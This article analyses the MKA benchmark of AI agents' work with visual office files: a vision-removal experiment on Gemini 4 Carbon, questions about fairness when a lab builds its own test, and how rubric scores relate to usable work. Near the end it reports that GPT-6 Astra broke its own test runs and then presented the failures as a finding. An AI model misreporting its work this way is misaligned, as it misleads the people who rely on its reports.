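Carbon attempted the MKA tasks with and without the `view_image` tool, using the same harness and 250-turn limit. Without the tool, it still had every file in the folder, web search, and software for recognising printed text and analysing images. It could write a program to report the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, but it could not view the photograph directly.

For comparison, Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment on GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work. They again used MKA's grader and the expert rubrics released with GDPval's public tasks. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

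| Change without `view_image` | MKA | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Climb-WSR | −5.94 points (−7.39 to −4.49) | No climb criteria |
| Overall WSR | −4.58 points (−5.51 to −3.65) | +0.08 points (−0.62 to +0.78) |
| Regression-WSR | −1.96 points | No regression criteria |
| Turns | 1.28 times as many | 0.95 times as many |
| Output tokens | 1.40 times as many | 1.05 times as many |
| Input tokens | 1.85 times as many | 0.89 times as many |

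The comparison uses overall WSR because GDPval doesn't split its criteria into climb and regression. Carbon scored 88.1% on GDPval with the tool and 88.2% without it. The intervals for the two tests are far apart, so sight does help on MKA in a way that it doesn't on GDPval. This is probably mainly because GDPval's text is easy to extract, but the public availability of these GDPval tasks may also matter. If Carbon saw some of them in training, it would have had less need to look at the files.

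Without `view_image`, Carbon also couldn't check the layout of its own slides and reports. But agents produce documents for GDPval too, and Carbon's score there didn't fall without the tool. So most of its drop on MKA probably came from being unable to see the input files, although MKA's rubrics may check layout more closely than GDPval's do.

The extra tokens would also raise Carbon's average cost per MKA task from $5.63 to about $9.25, assuming Google's December prices and the same share of cached input.

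### A machine part and a damaged road

Singh and colleagues compare the two versions of Carbon in detail on two tasks, the drawing of a metal part and the road inspection whose log omits damage.

| Average per run | Drawing, with viewer | Drawing, without | Road, with viewer | Road, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb-WSR | 76.3% | 63.3% | 86.7% | 14.3% |
| Overall WSR | 88.7% | 82.4% | 96.0% | 64.7% |
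| Turns | 21.7 | 51.0 | 43.0 | 76.5 |
| Input tokens | 1.36 million | 6.21 million | 4.87 million | 18.06 million |
| Output tokens | 64,100 | 113,900 | 94,000 | 207,500 |

Without the viewer, Carbon turned the drawing into text. One method used Braille characters, which on a computer have a grid of eight dots, two across and four down. Each character can represent eight pixels, with a dot for every dark one, and rows of characters together reproduce the lines of the drawing. A row of 100 characters covers only 200 pixels, so Carbon worked on small sections.

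Carbon also measured the part. It wrote code to find two edges, counted the pixels between them and used text recognition to read the dimension printed on the drawing. If the edges were 600 pixels apart and the label gave 3 inches, the scale would be 200 pixels to the inch. A hole 50 pixels from a wall would then be a quarter of an inch from it. Thirty of the agent's 49 code calls were for this kind of work.

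Of the two runs without the viewer, one caught the most important design problems and earned an Overall WSR of 86.2%, close to the average with the viewer. The other missed holes that were too close together and features that were too close to a wall, and earned 78.7%. All three runs with the viewer caught the problems. The 13-point difference in Climb-WSR is a rough figure because it comes from only five runs.

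On the road task, every run without the viewer failed to find the pothole. Carbon extracted the photographs, used image-processing software to map the cracks, and tried to match small patches of the photographs to pictures in the road damage manual. It also printed the photographs as text, using different characters for lighter and darker areas. This work took 67 of its 84 tool calls. Carbon then concluded each time that the photographs showed no unlisted damage.

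The pothole appeared in the shaded text as a dark cluster of characters, but Carbon did not recognise it. This approach suits technical drawings better because someone has already reduced the object to sharp lines and printed numbers, which code can measure. In a photograph, a hollow in the asphalt may differ from a stain or a shadow only in subtle shading. An agent preparing the flooring quote could use code to measure the kitchen on the plan, but it would probably miss the alcove in the photograph.

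The road workbook still scored 64.7% on Overall WSR because much of the rest was right. A client would have received a cost estimate that looked complete, with no sign that a pothole was missing. At December prices, the workbook would also have cost about $12 to produce, compared with $4 for the much better version.

### Is six points a lot?

A loss of 5.9 points looks small for a test that is supposed to depend on sight. Carbon scored 54.3% in DeepMind's main results, so without the viewer it would score about 48%. That is less than 2 points behind GPT-6 Astra, which had the viewer. The grader's mistakes may make the loss look slightly smaller than it is, since they shrink gaps by about 9%, but correcting for them would only raise it to about 6.5 points.

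Singh and colleagues concede that the loss is smaller than one might expect. They argue that Carbon partly made up for its lack of sight through persistence and code, which used many tokens and worked mainly on clean drawings. On photographs, ultrasound scans, X-rays and pictures of circuit boards, they report losses of 34 to 72 points in Climb-WSR, even though Carbon used 1.8 to 5.8 times as much computation. The loss was largest on the road task.

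The reply is convincing for the tasks they describe, but losses that large can't be common. An average loss of 5.94 points over 200 tasks totals 1,188 points. If no task scored higher without the viewer, at most 34 tasks could have lost 34 points or more each, and the other 166 would then have lost almost nothing. Failures on this scale therefore probably affect no more than about a sixth of the benchmark. Singh and colleagues do not report losses by task or sector, which would show where sight matters most.

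The experiment took away Carbon's way of looking at the pictures but left the image files in the folder. Carbon could still get information from them, as it did when it measured the drawing through Braille dots. To find out whether the tasks can be done without the pictures, DeepMind would have to delete the files too, and the score would probably fall further.

The loss may also be small because Carbon is not very good at interpreting images. Even with the viewer, it missed about 46% of the points for climb criteria, and presumably some of those misses came from misreading pictures. Removing the viewer can't take away points that a model was already missing. A model that interprets images better might lose far more than 6 points on the same tasks.

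Internet access could also have reduced the loss, since Carbon could search online for what it couldn't see. Running both versions offline would show how much this matters.

Singh and colleagues ran the experiment only on Carbon, and they warn that other models may rely on vision more or less than Carbon does. GPT-6 Astra, which normally takes fewer turns than Carbon, might stop working on a Braille drawing sooner, while Claude Fable 5.2 might continue for longer.

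### How well do models see when they look?

DeepMind attributes the weakness of today's agents to a bias toward text and code, but other evidence suggests that models also misread many of the pictures they do look at.

Singh and colleagues cite two earlier papers on this problem. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports failures at basic geometry, such as tracing shapes, and *Vision language models are biased* (2025) reports that models tend to answer from what they have learnt from text instead of from the picture. The models in both papers are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence about Carbon or Fable 5.2.

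More recently, *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 161 questions, each about a set of images from the life sciences, such as cell photographs and maps of DNA. In August 2026, the best two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered only 26.5% of the questions correctly. According to the paper, scientists in the relevant fields find such questions straightforward.

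The models received the images directly with the questions, so text-and-code bias can't explain these results. For each model, 83% to 93% of the errors came from misreading the image, for example by miscounting cells, taking a value from the wrong place or misunderstanding the type of diagram. Faulty arithmetic accounted for 4% to 11%, and misapplied science for 2% to 6%. An AI model sorted the errors, so the exact shares are less certain than the large difference between image misreading and the other two causes.

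Scores were much higher by November, when Artificial Analysis published VIALS-AA, its own version of the test. Carbon came first with 64%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63%. VIALS-AA counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in all three attempts. By that standard, the best models in August had scored under 17%. But the November models were newer, and VIALS-AA let them use code and an image viewer to enlarge details. The results don't show how much of the gain came from better vision and how much from better tools.

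Models use those tools in very different ways. One VIALS-AA question shows a gel, a jelly-like slab in which biologists separate proteins. The model has to find protein spot 22 and read its approximate mass from the vertical axis. The correct answer is 40 to 50 kilodaltons (kDa).

GPT-6 Astra opened the picture, enlarged it to four times its size, looked again and gave the right answer, all in six turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns. It measured the positions of reference bands, whose masses are known, and calculated the mass of the spot from them. On a gel, the logarithm of the mass changes roughly evenly with position, so for a spot at height *y* between two bands at *y*₁ and *y*₂, the mass *m* is given by:

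log *m* = log *m*₁ + (log *m*₂ − log *m*₁) × (*y* − *y*₁) ÷ (*y*₂ − *y*₁)

Sonnet 5.5 got 48.7 kDa for the faint spot, which is within the correct range. It got 53.0 kDa for the printed label "22", which was 13 pixels higher. Grok 4.7, from SpaceX's AI division, viewed 20 images over 27 turns and used grids and guide lines, but still answered 50 to 70 kDa. Artificial Analysis suggests that Grok measured the position of the label instead of the spot.

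The number of times an agent looks at a picture is therefore a poor measure of how well it sees. Across the whole test, Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls. Consistency across repeated attempts is more revealing. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three-quarters of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but Kimi solved only 45% all three times, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63%. DeepMind's main MKA results come from one run per task, so they can't show which models read pictures reliably.

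The ranking is different too. GPT-6 Astra was 1 point behind Carbon on VIALS-AA but 4 points behind on MKA, probably because MKA also tests how well an agent combines files, follows long instructions and produces documents. If so, a model could fall behind on MKA without being worse than its rivals at interpreting images.

### A test with less to read

*Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Andon Labs, comes closer to testing sight by itself. Models are given photographs of an apartment and must draw its floor plan. Photographs of rooms are familiar to these models. The hard part is working out how the rooms connect and keeping their sizes in proportion when no single photograph shows the whole apartment.

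The second version is for agents only. According to Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2*, each agent works through 50 apartments, with around 20 photographs of each, and keeps a notepad from one apartment to the next. Photographs of rooms usually contain little text, so text recognition would help little. They also resemble the road photographs, where Carbon's workarounds failed, more than the mechanical drawing.

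Blueprint-Bench 2 also has a useful way of dealing with points that an agent could earn without understanding the pictures. Its leaderboard converts each raw score to a scale on which a random floor plan gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1:

normalised score = (raw score − random score) ÷ (perfect score − random score)

MKA has no such baseline, but Carbon's estimated score without the viewer, 48.4%, can serve as a rough one. With 48.4% as zero, Carbon's normal score of 54.3% becomes (54.3 − 48.4) ÷ (100 − 48.4), or about 0.11. The viewer therefore earned Carbon only about a ninth of the points it would otherwise have missed. This shows that most of an MKA score can come from skills other than sight. However, 0.11 is not a measure of Carbon's visual ability, because not all of the points it would have missed depend on sight.

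### Does any high scorer lack image input?

If a model that can't take in images scored near the top of MKA, that would be strong evidence that the test doesn't need sight. No model in Artificial Analysis' launch article appears to fit that description.

Both Chinese models, the most likely to be text-only, also accept images. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 leads on tasks that call for a text answer, and DeepSeek's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists it as taking both images and text. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which is on the cost-performance frontier, accepts text, images, speech and video, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.6-Pro*. The other ten models come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose main models have accepted images for years.

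Artificial Analysis tests models without vision on other benchmarks. VIALS-AA includes some, which have to interpret scientific images they can't see. AA-Briefcase, its test of long office projects, gives the image viewer only to models that support vision. Running a few strong text-only models on MKA in the same way would show whether Carbon's 48% without a viewer is typical or unusually high.

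## Can a test built by one of the competitors be fair?

Google DeepMind wrote the MKA tasks, has the answers, and has its own models in the ranking. The safeguards make crude cheating unlikely, and Gemini 4 Carbon's second place fits its strong result on a visual test from another company. But the leading models are only two or three points apart, and an unfair advantage of that size would be very hard to detect.

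### What Google had to gain

Google released Carbon on the day it launched MKA. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model's release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November at 16:00 UTC. Google's post about MKA has the same time stamp. In the post's summary, Doshi and Caine invite readers to see how Carbon performs.

The trade press noticed the conflict of interest. Two days after the launch, Rijo asked whether a "vendor-built test" could guide companies choosing an AI agent. He also pointed out that Google's post describes Carbon as "#2 in quality among the models we tested" and compares its cost with the top model's, but doesn't name the top model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

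Singh and colleagues name the winner in the opening summary of DeepMind's paper, but they also make some smaller choices there that flatter Carbon. They write that Fable 5.2 and Carbon achieved the highest scores, although by their own statistics Claude Opus 5.5 is tied with both. They stress how few tokens Carbon used compared with Fable 5.2, but don't mention that GPT-6 Astra used far fewer. All the figures are in the paper's tables, so nobody who reads that far will be misled. Many people read only the summary, though, and having an outside company run the test doesn't change how DeepMind words it.

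### Gemini's part in the design

The paper's acknowledgements list Gemini Argon and Gemini Carbon as "AI co-authors, coding collaborators, and editors" that helped design the benchmark, analyse the results and write the paper. Both models are also in the public ranking.

Human experts wrote the tasks and rubrics, but Singh and colleagues do not say what the Gemini models contributed to the design. If the models helped edit the prompts, for example, some instructions might be slightly easier for Gemini to follow than for other models.

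Carbon would not have retained the tasks from this work, because using a model doesn't change it. It could only have learned them if Google had put records of the work into its training data. The acknowledgement is weak evidence in Google's favour, because Carbon must already have been capable while the researchers were still working on the benchmark, so much of its training probably took place before the test was finished.

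That argument won't apply to future Gemini models. Google will have had all 200 tasks and their answers throughout the next generation's development, so its access to them will matter more with each release.

### What the safeguards rule out

| Safeguard | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis runs the models and publishes the ranking | Google misreporting the public scores or giving Carbon extra attempts | Tasks and rubrics that happen to suit Gemini |
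| Every model works in Stirrup | Tools and instructions designed around Gemini | Google training Gemini to work well in Stirrup, whose code is public |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna marks the work | A Gemini judge favouring Gemini models | Errors in the rubrics, and possible favouritism towards OpenAI |
| The tasks are private | Models learning the answers from the internet | Google using the tasks itself |

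The first two safeguards address differences in how AI labs prompt their models. Artificial Analysis co-founder Micah Hill-Smith said on the AI Engineer podcast at the start of 2026 that the company runs its own tests because of these differences. He gave the example of Google, which used an elaborate prompting method to get Gemini 1.0 Ultra a higher score than GPT-4 on a well-known test of general knowledge. Google couldn't do that on the MKA leaderboard, because every model gets the same instructions.

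A lab could also give the testers access to a better model than the one it sells. To catch this, Artificial Analysis has a "mystery shopper" policy. It opens accounts that don't use its own web address and repeats its tests through them, so the lab can't tell who is asking. Hill-Smith said no lab had objected, since each wants to be sure its competitors can't manipulate the results.

### Does second place prove that the test is fair?

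Google's researchers included Fable 5.2, although Carbon would have come first in the paper without it. Few readers would have found the omission odd, because Artificial Analysis described Fable 5.2 as "recently released" at the time. Including it is a good sign of the researchers' honesty. OpenAI did something similar in 2025 when it published GDPval, its own test of office work, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in first place.

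However, a rival's win only rules out a large advantage for Google. Carbon scored 54.3% and finished second, behind Fable 5.2. If 3 of those points came from Google's inside knowledge of the test, Carbon would otherwise have scored 51.3% and finished third, behind Opus 5.5 at 53.0%.

A result from another company's test is more useful. Carbon also came first when Artificial Analysis ran VIALS-AA, Handshake AI's test of scientific images, so its high score on MKA is not surprising. But VIALS-AA is too different from MKA to rule out that Carbon gained a few points because Google DeepMind helped build MKA.

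### Who can see the private tasks?

Singh and colleagues say they kept the 200 tasks private to prevent contamination. This helps guard against contamination in other companies' models, but not in DeepMind's. DeepMind wrote the test and ran its own experiments on the tasks, so its researchers clearly have the full set.

Neither the paper nor the launch article from Artificial Analysis says who else at Google can see the tasks, whether the teams that train Gemini are barred from using them, or whether Google filters them out of its training data. DeepMind may well have strict rules about this, but it hasn't published any.

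Carbon almost certainly didn't memorise the answers. A model that had learned the rubrics by heart should score close to 100%, and Carbon missed almost half of the points on the harder criteria. There are less obvious ways to benefit from having the tasks, and they don't require anyone to cheat deliberately:

- **Training on similar work.** DeepMind knows what kinds of files, instructions and criteria the test contains. It could ask the same experts for more tasks like these and train Gemini on them. Competitors have only the ten public samples to go by.
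- **Choosing between versions.** Developers usually produce several candidate versions of a model and release the one that does best on their internal tests. If MKA is one of those tests, the chosen version will tend to be one that got lucky on these 200 tasks.

If Google picked the version of Carbon with the highest MKA score, that score would probably be inflated by luck. Suppose Google had ten equally good versions whose scores varied by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen version would score about 1.5 points too high, which is more than Carbon's 1.3-point lead over Opus 5.5. There is no evidence that Google chose Carbon this way, but Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't have chosen a model this way without access to the tasks.

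Other companies' computers process the tasks when the test runs. To test Fable 5.2, the harness sends the prompt and parts of the files to Anthropic's model, and the grader sends each rubric, including the expected answers, to OpenAI's model. AI companies generally promise business customers not to train on their data. If DeepMind publicly promised not to train on the MKA tasks, that would answer much of the concern about the benchmark.

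### How independent is Artificial Analysis?

Artificial Analysis earns money in two main ways, its founders told AI Engineer in an interview. Large companies subscribe to its reports on choosing and using AI, and companies that build AI pay for private tests of their products. Nobody pays to appear on the public website, and co-founder George Cameron said, "You can't pay us for better results."

The labs that Artificial Analysis ranks can still be its customers. On its page for business clients, it invites model labs to get in touch about "private benchmarking and launch support". Neither Artificial Analysis nor DeepMind says whether MKA involved any payment, or whether Google is a customer. Artificial Analysis also benefited from the launch, because it is the only company that hosts the leaderboard.

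None of this suggests that Artificial Analysis would adjust a score for Google. Its business depends on customers believing its numbers, and a lab that discovered favouritism towards a rival would have good reason to expose it. A more realistic worry is that, if it wants more exclusive launches, it may be slow to ask a partner awkward questions, such as who has access to the private tasks.

Artificial Analysis names eight backers on its website. Google isn't one of them, but several have links to the industry. Adam D'Angelo has sat on OpenAI's board. Guillermo Rauch runs the software company Vercel, a launch partner in the Cyber Index Alliance. Artificial Analysis (2026) set up the alliance in September to test AI on computer security. Shawn Wang hosted the podcast on which the founders explained their independence rules.

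MKA is one of many tests that Artificial Analysis runs but didn't write. FrontierCode 2.0 comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent, and AutomationBench comes from the software company Zapier. IBM and NVIDIA, which both make AI models, are partners in the Cyber Index Alliance, whose index combines three tests that are either open or contributed by partners. MKA differs in how directly its maker benefits from a high rank, though it doesn't affect Artificial Analysis's main ranking, the Intelligence Index.

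Private tests make up 60% of that index, and according to Artificial Analysis the October 2026 version was the first in which they formed a majority. Judging by the published weights, half of the 60% comes from tests that Artificial Analysis wrote itself and half from Cognition, Zapier and the physicists behind CritPt. The change makes the index harder to game, but readers have to trust the organisations that hold the questions more.

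MKA could partly copy the way CritPt is graded. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis explains that an official grading server marks the CritPt answers, so the company that runs the models doesn't also have to mark their answers. The equivalent for MKA would be an outside body, with no models in the ranking, that keeps the rubrics and marks the work.

### Two warnings from 2025

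Two similar disputes arose in 2025, one over a lab's access to a private test and the other over a neutral host that gave some labs better opportunities than others.

The research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January 2025, it emerged that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, though it had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role.

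Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open, and said its contract had kept it from disclosing the arrangement sooner. It then set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. When it tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the problems. The low score doesn't prove that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because OpenAI's own test had used a different version of the model, more computing power and an earlier selection of problems. Epoch AI now acknowledges its partnership with OpenAI on its website.

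MKA does better than FrontierMath on disclosure, since DeepMind's name was on the paper from the first day, but worse on access. Epoch AI can compare a model's results on the FrontierMath problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its results on the ones Epoch held back. Nobody can make that comparison for MKA, because DeepMind has the answers to every task.

The other dispute was about Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, reported that a few large labs could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The paper also reported that large labs received far more of the site's data than others did. When the researchers increased the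 share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Arena disputed some of the figures. It replied that any developer could test models before release, and that it had published its policy on this in March 2024. It rejected the idea of showing scores for unreleased models, but agreed to change how it chooses which models people see. Cohere also had an interest, because its own models were in the ranking.

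Arena has since built a large business selling evaluations to the kind of companies it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a paid service introduced in September 2025 had annualized revenue of $100 million by June 2026. Commercial ties between labs and the companies that rank them are now normal, so Artificial Analysis isn't unusual in having them.

The training experiment matters most for MKA because it suggests that a lab can gain a lot from training on material that resembles a test, even if it never trains on the test itself. DeepMind is better placed than anyone else to produce material that resembles MKA.

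### What outsiders can check

The ten public sample tasks allow some useful checks. An architect could judge whether the expected answers in the construction rubric are right. A researcher could look for criteria that reward a style of report instead of correct content, then see whether Gemini models tend to write in that style. Anthropic or OpenAI could run the same checks, and they have a strong incentive to publish any problem they find.

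The ten sample tasks are of little use for measuring an advantage in the scores. The margin of error for a comparison between two leading models is about 3.2 points on 200 tasks, so it would be about 14 points on ten (3.2 × √20). DeepMind also chose the samples itself, and future models may have seen them in training.

A better test would need new tasks that DeepMind has never seen. Suppose Artificial Analysis paid experts to write another 200 in the same way, and Carbon's lead over GPT-6 Astra fell from 4 points on the old tasks to 1 point on the new ones. That would suggest that Carbon had benefited from Google's access to the old set. But each lead has a margin of error of about 3.1 points, so the margin for the change between them would be:

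√(3.1² + 3.1²) ≈ 4.4 points

So even 200 new tasks could not confirm a 3-point advantage from this one pair of models. Comparing several Gemini models with several rivals, and repeating the comparison as new models come out, would help somewhat. Experts would need at least 600 hours to write the new tasks, if they worked as fast as DeepMind's did. DeepMind could do much less work by stating who can see the existing tasks and letting an outside auditor check that those tasks stay out of Gemini's training data.

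## What does a score say about real office work?

Claude Fable 5.2's Overall WSR of 73% means that its average deliverable missed about a quarter of the points on the rubric. MKA doesn't measure whether the file was good enough to use, how long a person would need to repair it, or whether that person would notice the errors, all of which an employer would want to know. Results are less impressive on tests that come closer to measuring these things. On a set of paid freelance projects, the same model still falls short of a professional more than half the time.

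### What the missing quarter can contain

The average rubric has about 71 criteria, so a deliverable that misses 27% of the points fails about 19 criteria, if it fails low-weight and high-weight criteria at the same rate. How much those failures matter depends on which criteria they are.

The rubric for the flooring quote is worth 15 points. Two very different quotes could each earn 11 of them, or 73%:

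- The first recommends single boxes instead of pallets, which loses 4 points. A manager who knows the supplier's prices changes one line and sends the quote.
- The second leaves out the alcove and the customer's name, which loses 3 points and 1 point. A second measuring error happens to keep the total area within the tolerance. The manager adds the name, sends the quote, and hears about the alcove from the fitter.

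As with the alcove, mistakes in reading pictures often leave work that looks finished. This would have been true of the staffing workbook with the wrong department at the top and the road estimate without its pothole. To find the error, a reviewer would have to go back to the charts or photographs, which is a large part of the original job. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) found that Fable 5.2's weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. These weaknesses are presumably also harder to spot.

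Completeness may also matter less to a client than a rubric implies. The legal AI company Harvey asked human experts to choose between pairs of otherwise comprehensive answers. According to Artificial Analysis, the experts said invented claims were a main reason for their choices. MKA's grader mostly ignores such claims.

Marking some criteria as essential can make a score better reflect whether the work is useful. The coding test FrontierCode 2.0 assesses whether the person in charge of a software project would accept the agent's change. Some checks are "blocking", and a change that fails any of them scores zero. MKA gives some criteria more weight, so failing them loses more points, but no single error can make the whole deliverable fail.

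### When would an agent save money?

Suppose a person would charge *h* to do a job from scratch, the agent costs *a*, and someone charges *r* to check the agent's file. The file is usable with probability *p*. If it isn't, the person does the whole job after all. The expected cost of trying the agent first is:

*a* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*h*

This is less than *h* only if *p* is greater than (*a* + *r*) ÷ *h*.

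If the flooring quote takes a person three hours at $40 an hour, *h* is $120. If the agent costs $6, about the price of an MKA task with Gemini 4 Carbon, and checking its work takes 45 minutes, or $30, each attempt costs $36. The company would save money if more than 30% of the quotes were usable. With Fable 5.2, at about $35 per task, the threshold would rise to 54%.

Checking time matters even more. If the reviewer has to spend two and a half hours measuring the whole plan again, the threshold for the $6 agent rises to 88%. Visual work is likely to need this kind of check. But repairing a file is often quicker than starting again, which would lower the threshold.

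An MKA score can't supply *p*, because an average doesn't show how many files were usable. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) addressed the economic question by analysing whether models with human oversight could do its tasks faster and more cheaply than experts working alone.

### Why the authors' hours are not a human benchmark

In DeepMind's paper, experts spent 3 to 8 hours on each task, while the four agents averaged between about 18 and 83 minutes. Dividing the longest expert time by the shortest agent average would make the agent about 26 times as fast.

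The experts' hours can't be compared directly with the agent's time, because they also include collecting the files and writing the rubric, while the agent only had to solve the task. If solving the task took a third of the expert's time, the human range would be 1 hour to 2 hours 40 minutes, which includes Fable 5.2's average of 83 minutes.

A third is only a guess, since Singh and colleagues don't report the solution time separately. Even the true figure would be a poor basis for comparison, because the authors had chosen the files and knew where the important details were. A colleague opening the folder for the first time would probably need longer. The agents' times also leave out the checking that a person would have to do afterwards.

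### What the tasks leave out

MKA has no measured human score. Every task comes with an expert's solution, but the same expert wrote the rubric, so that solution should score close to 100%. The second expert's check doesn't show how well a person would score without seeing the answer.

An independent professional might score 95%, or only 80% if the rubric contains many choices that competent people disagree on. Fable 5.2's 73% would be about 77% of the human score in the first case and 92% in the second. DeepMind could measure the human score by giving some of the tasks to experts who haven't seen them and marking their work with the same grader.

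The agents also work alone. Someone preparing the flooring quote might phone the customer to ask whether the built-in wardrobe needs flooring. An MKA agent that stops to ask gets only an automatic prompt to continue, so it has to guess. Nobody changes the instructions partway through or sends a corrected price list.

In two of its other tests, AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis gives agents a tool to abandon a task and explain why, for example because an important file is missing. DeepMind's list of MKA tools doesn't include one. Agents would rarely need it in MKA, because the tasks should all be possible, but office workers sometimes have to recognise that a request makes no sense.

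An MKA score also leaves out the parts of a job done away from a computer. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. He adds that in most jobs, using a computer is one task among many. Among the professionals MKA covers, for example, land surveyors also visit sites and radiologists also talk to patients.

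### Tests that measure work in other ways

Five other tests cover parts of what MKA leaves out: GDPval, AA-Briefcase, APEX-Agents and GDP.pdf, all mentioned earlier, and the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 in a paper of the same name. It gives agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do.

| Test | The work | What the main score counts | Compares agents with people |
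|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Single assignments from 44 occupations | How often experts prefer one deliverable to another | Yes |
| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | Results at least as good as a professional's | Yes |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 assignments from four long projects | Rubric results and comparisons with other models' work | No |
| APEX-Agents | Projects in banking, consulting and law | Tasks that pass on a single attempt | No |
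| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional PDFs | Answers that meet every criterion | No |
| MKA | Finished work from folders of visual files | Points on a rubric | No |

**GDPval** compares AI work with human work most directly. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work, and experts compare the deliverables without knowing who or what made them. This avoids the problem of adding up criteria, because an expert who sees a fatal error can prefer the other file. In October 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues reported that the best models were approaching experts' work in quality and improving at a roughly steady rate.

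That result is now old, and Artificial Analysis's version, GDPval-AA, can't update it because it compares models only with each other, not with people. Three AI judges compare the models' work, and the scores are **Elo ratings**, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Artificial Analysis fixed one DeepSeek model at 1600 and rated the others relative to it, so a higher rating means a better model. GDPval may also have become too easy, since Carbon earned 88% of the rubric points on its public tasks.

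**The Remote Labor Index** comes closest to testing whether a client could accept the work. It began with 240 projects in 23 fields, and in October 2025 the best agent matched a professional on only 2.5% of them. About 46% of the failures involved work below professional standard, and about 36% involved incomplete or malformed files.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), gives Fable 5.2 a score of 41.3% at high effort. Its table lists Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21% each. Anthropic was advertising its own model, but the gap is far too large to be luck, since the margin of error for a score of 41% on 240 projects is about 6 points.

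Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as Opus 5.5 on these projects, yet it leads by less than 4 points on MKA. This may be partly because a client accepts or rejects a whole project. Suppose a project has 20 essential requirements, and an agent has the same independent chance of meeting each one. Raising that chance from 92.5% to 95.7% would roughly double the share of projects the agent completes, from about 21% (0.925²⁰) to about 41% (0.957²⁰).

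Small gains on MKA could be worth more to an employer than they look if they come from meeting requirements that determine whether the work is usable.

**AA-Briefcase** tests longer projects. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes four, in data science, product management, banking operations and heavy-industry strategy. Each runs over several simulated weeks, with up to five tasks per week. Some of the requirements are hidden in the project files, which include chat logs, interview transcripts, emails and board papers, whereas an MKA agent gets its requirements in the prompt.

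The projects span multiple weeks, but the agent does every task in a separate run and doesn't see its own earlier work. In later weeks it may receive standard versions of the earlier results, which are the same for every model. This is fairer, because one bad week doesn't affect the later ones, but it also means that agents never have to deal with mistakes they made in earlier tasks. They also can't ask anyone questions.

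AI judges check each deliverable against a rubric. They also compare it with another model's deliverable, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. Artificial Analysis combines the three results into an Elo rating. On 3 December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 1811, ahead of Opus 5.5 with 1796 and Fable 5.2 with 1781, all at maximum effort.

**APEX-Agents** is closer to MKA in form because the agent works through many files in a simulated workplace, but it covers only three professions. Artificial Analysis runs 452 of its tasks three times each and measures how often a single attempt passes.

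**GDP.pdf** is the narrowest of the five. Its 100 tasks draw on 4,592 pages, about 46 per task. The tasks have 1,275 criteria in total, just under 13 each, and an answer counts only if it meets every criterion for its task.

Gemini 4 Neon's scores of 33.4% on GDP.pdf and 56% on MKA measure different things. GDP.pdf counts only fully correct answers, so a model can meet most of the criteria and still score only about a third. Tasks have 12.75 criteria on average. If Neon met each criterion independently with the same probability *q*, then *q* to the power of 12.75 would equal 0.334, which makes *q* about 92%. Its failures probably cluster in the harder tasks, so the true average is likely lower.

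### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI took a more direct approach by giving models the work of its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first full round, held in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

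In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, meeting an average of 65% of the rubric items that Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye treat this as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected every piece of work from the two models or sent it back for revision. They also warn that the score doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have earned their points on the easier items.

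Their examples show how serious one mistake can be. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models, but set their token limits so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Even if the report had been well written and correctly formatted, its main conclusion would have been wrong. In a graphic design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but put too much information in its chart.

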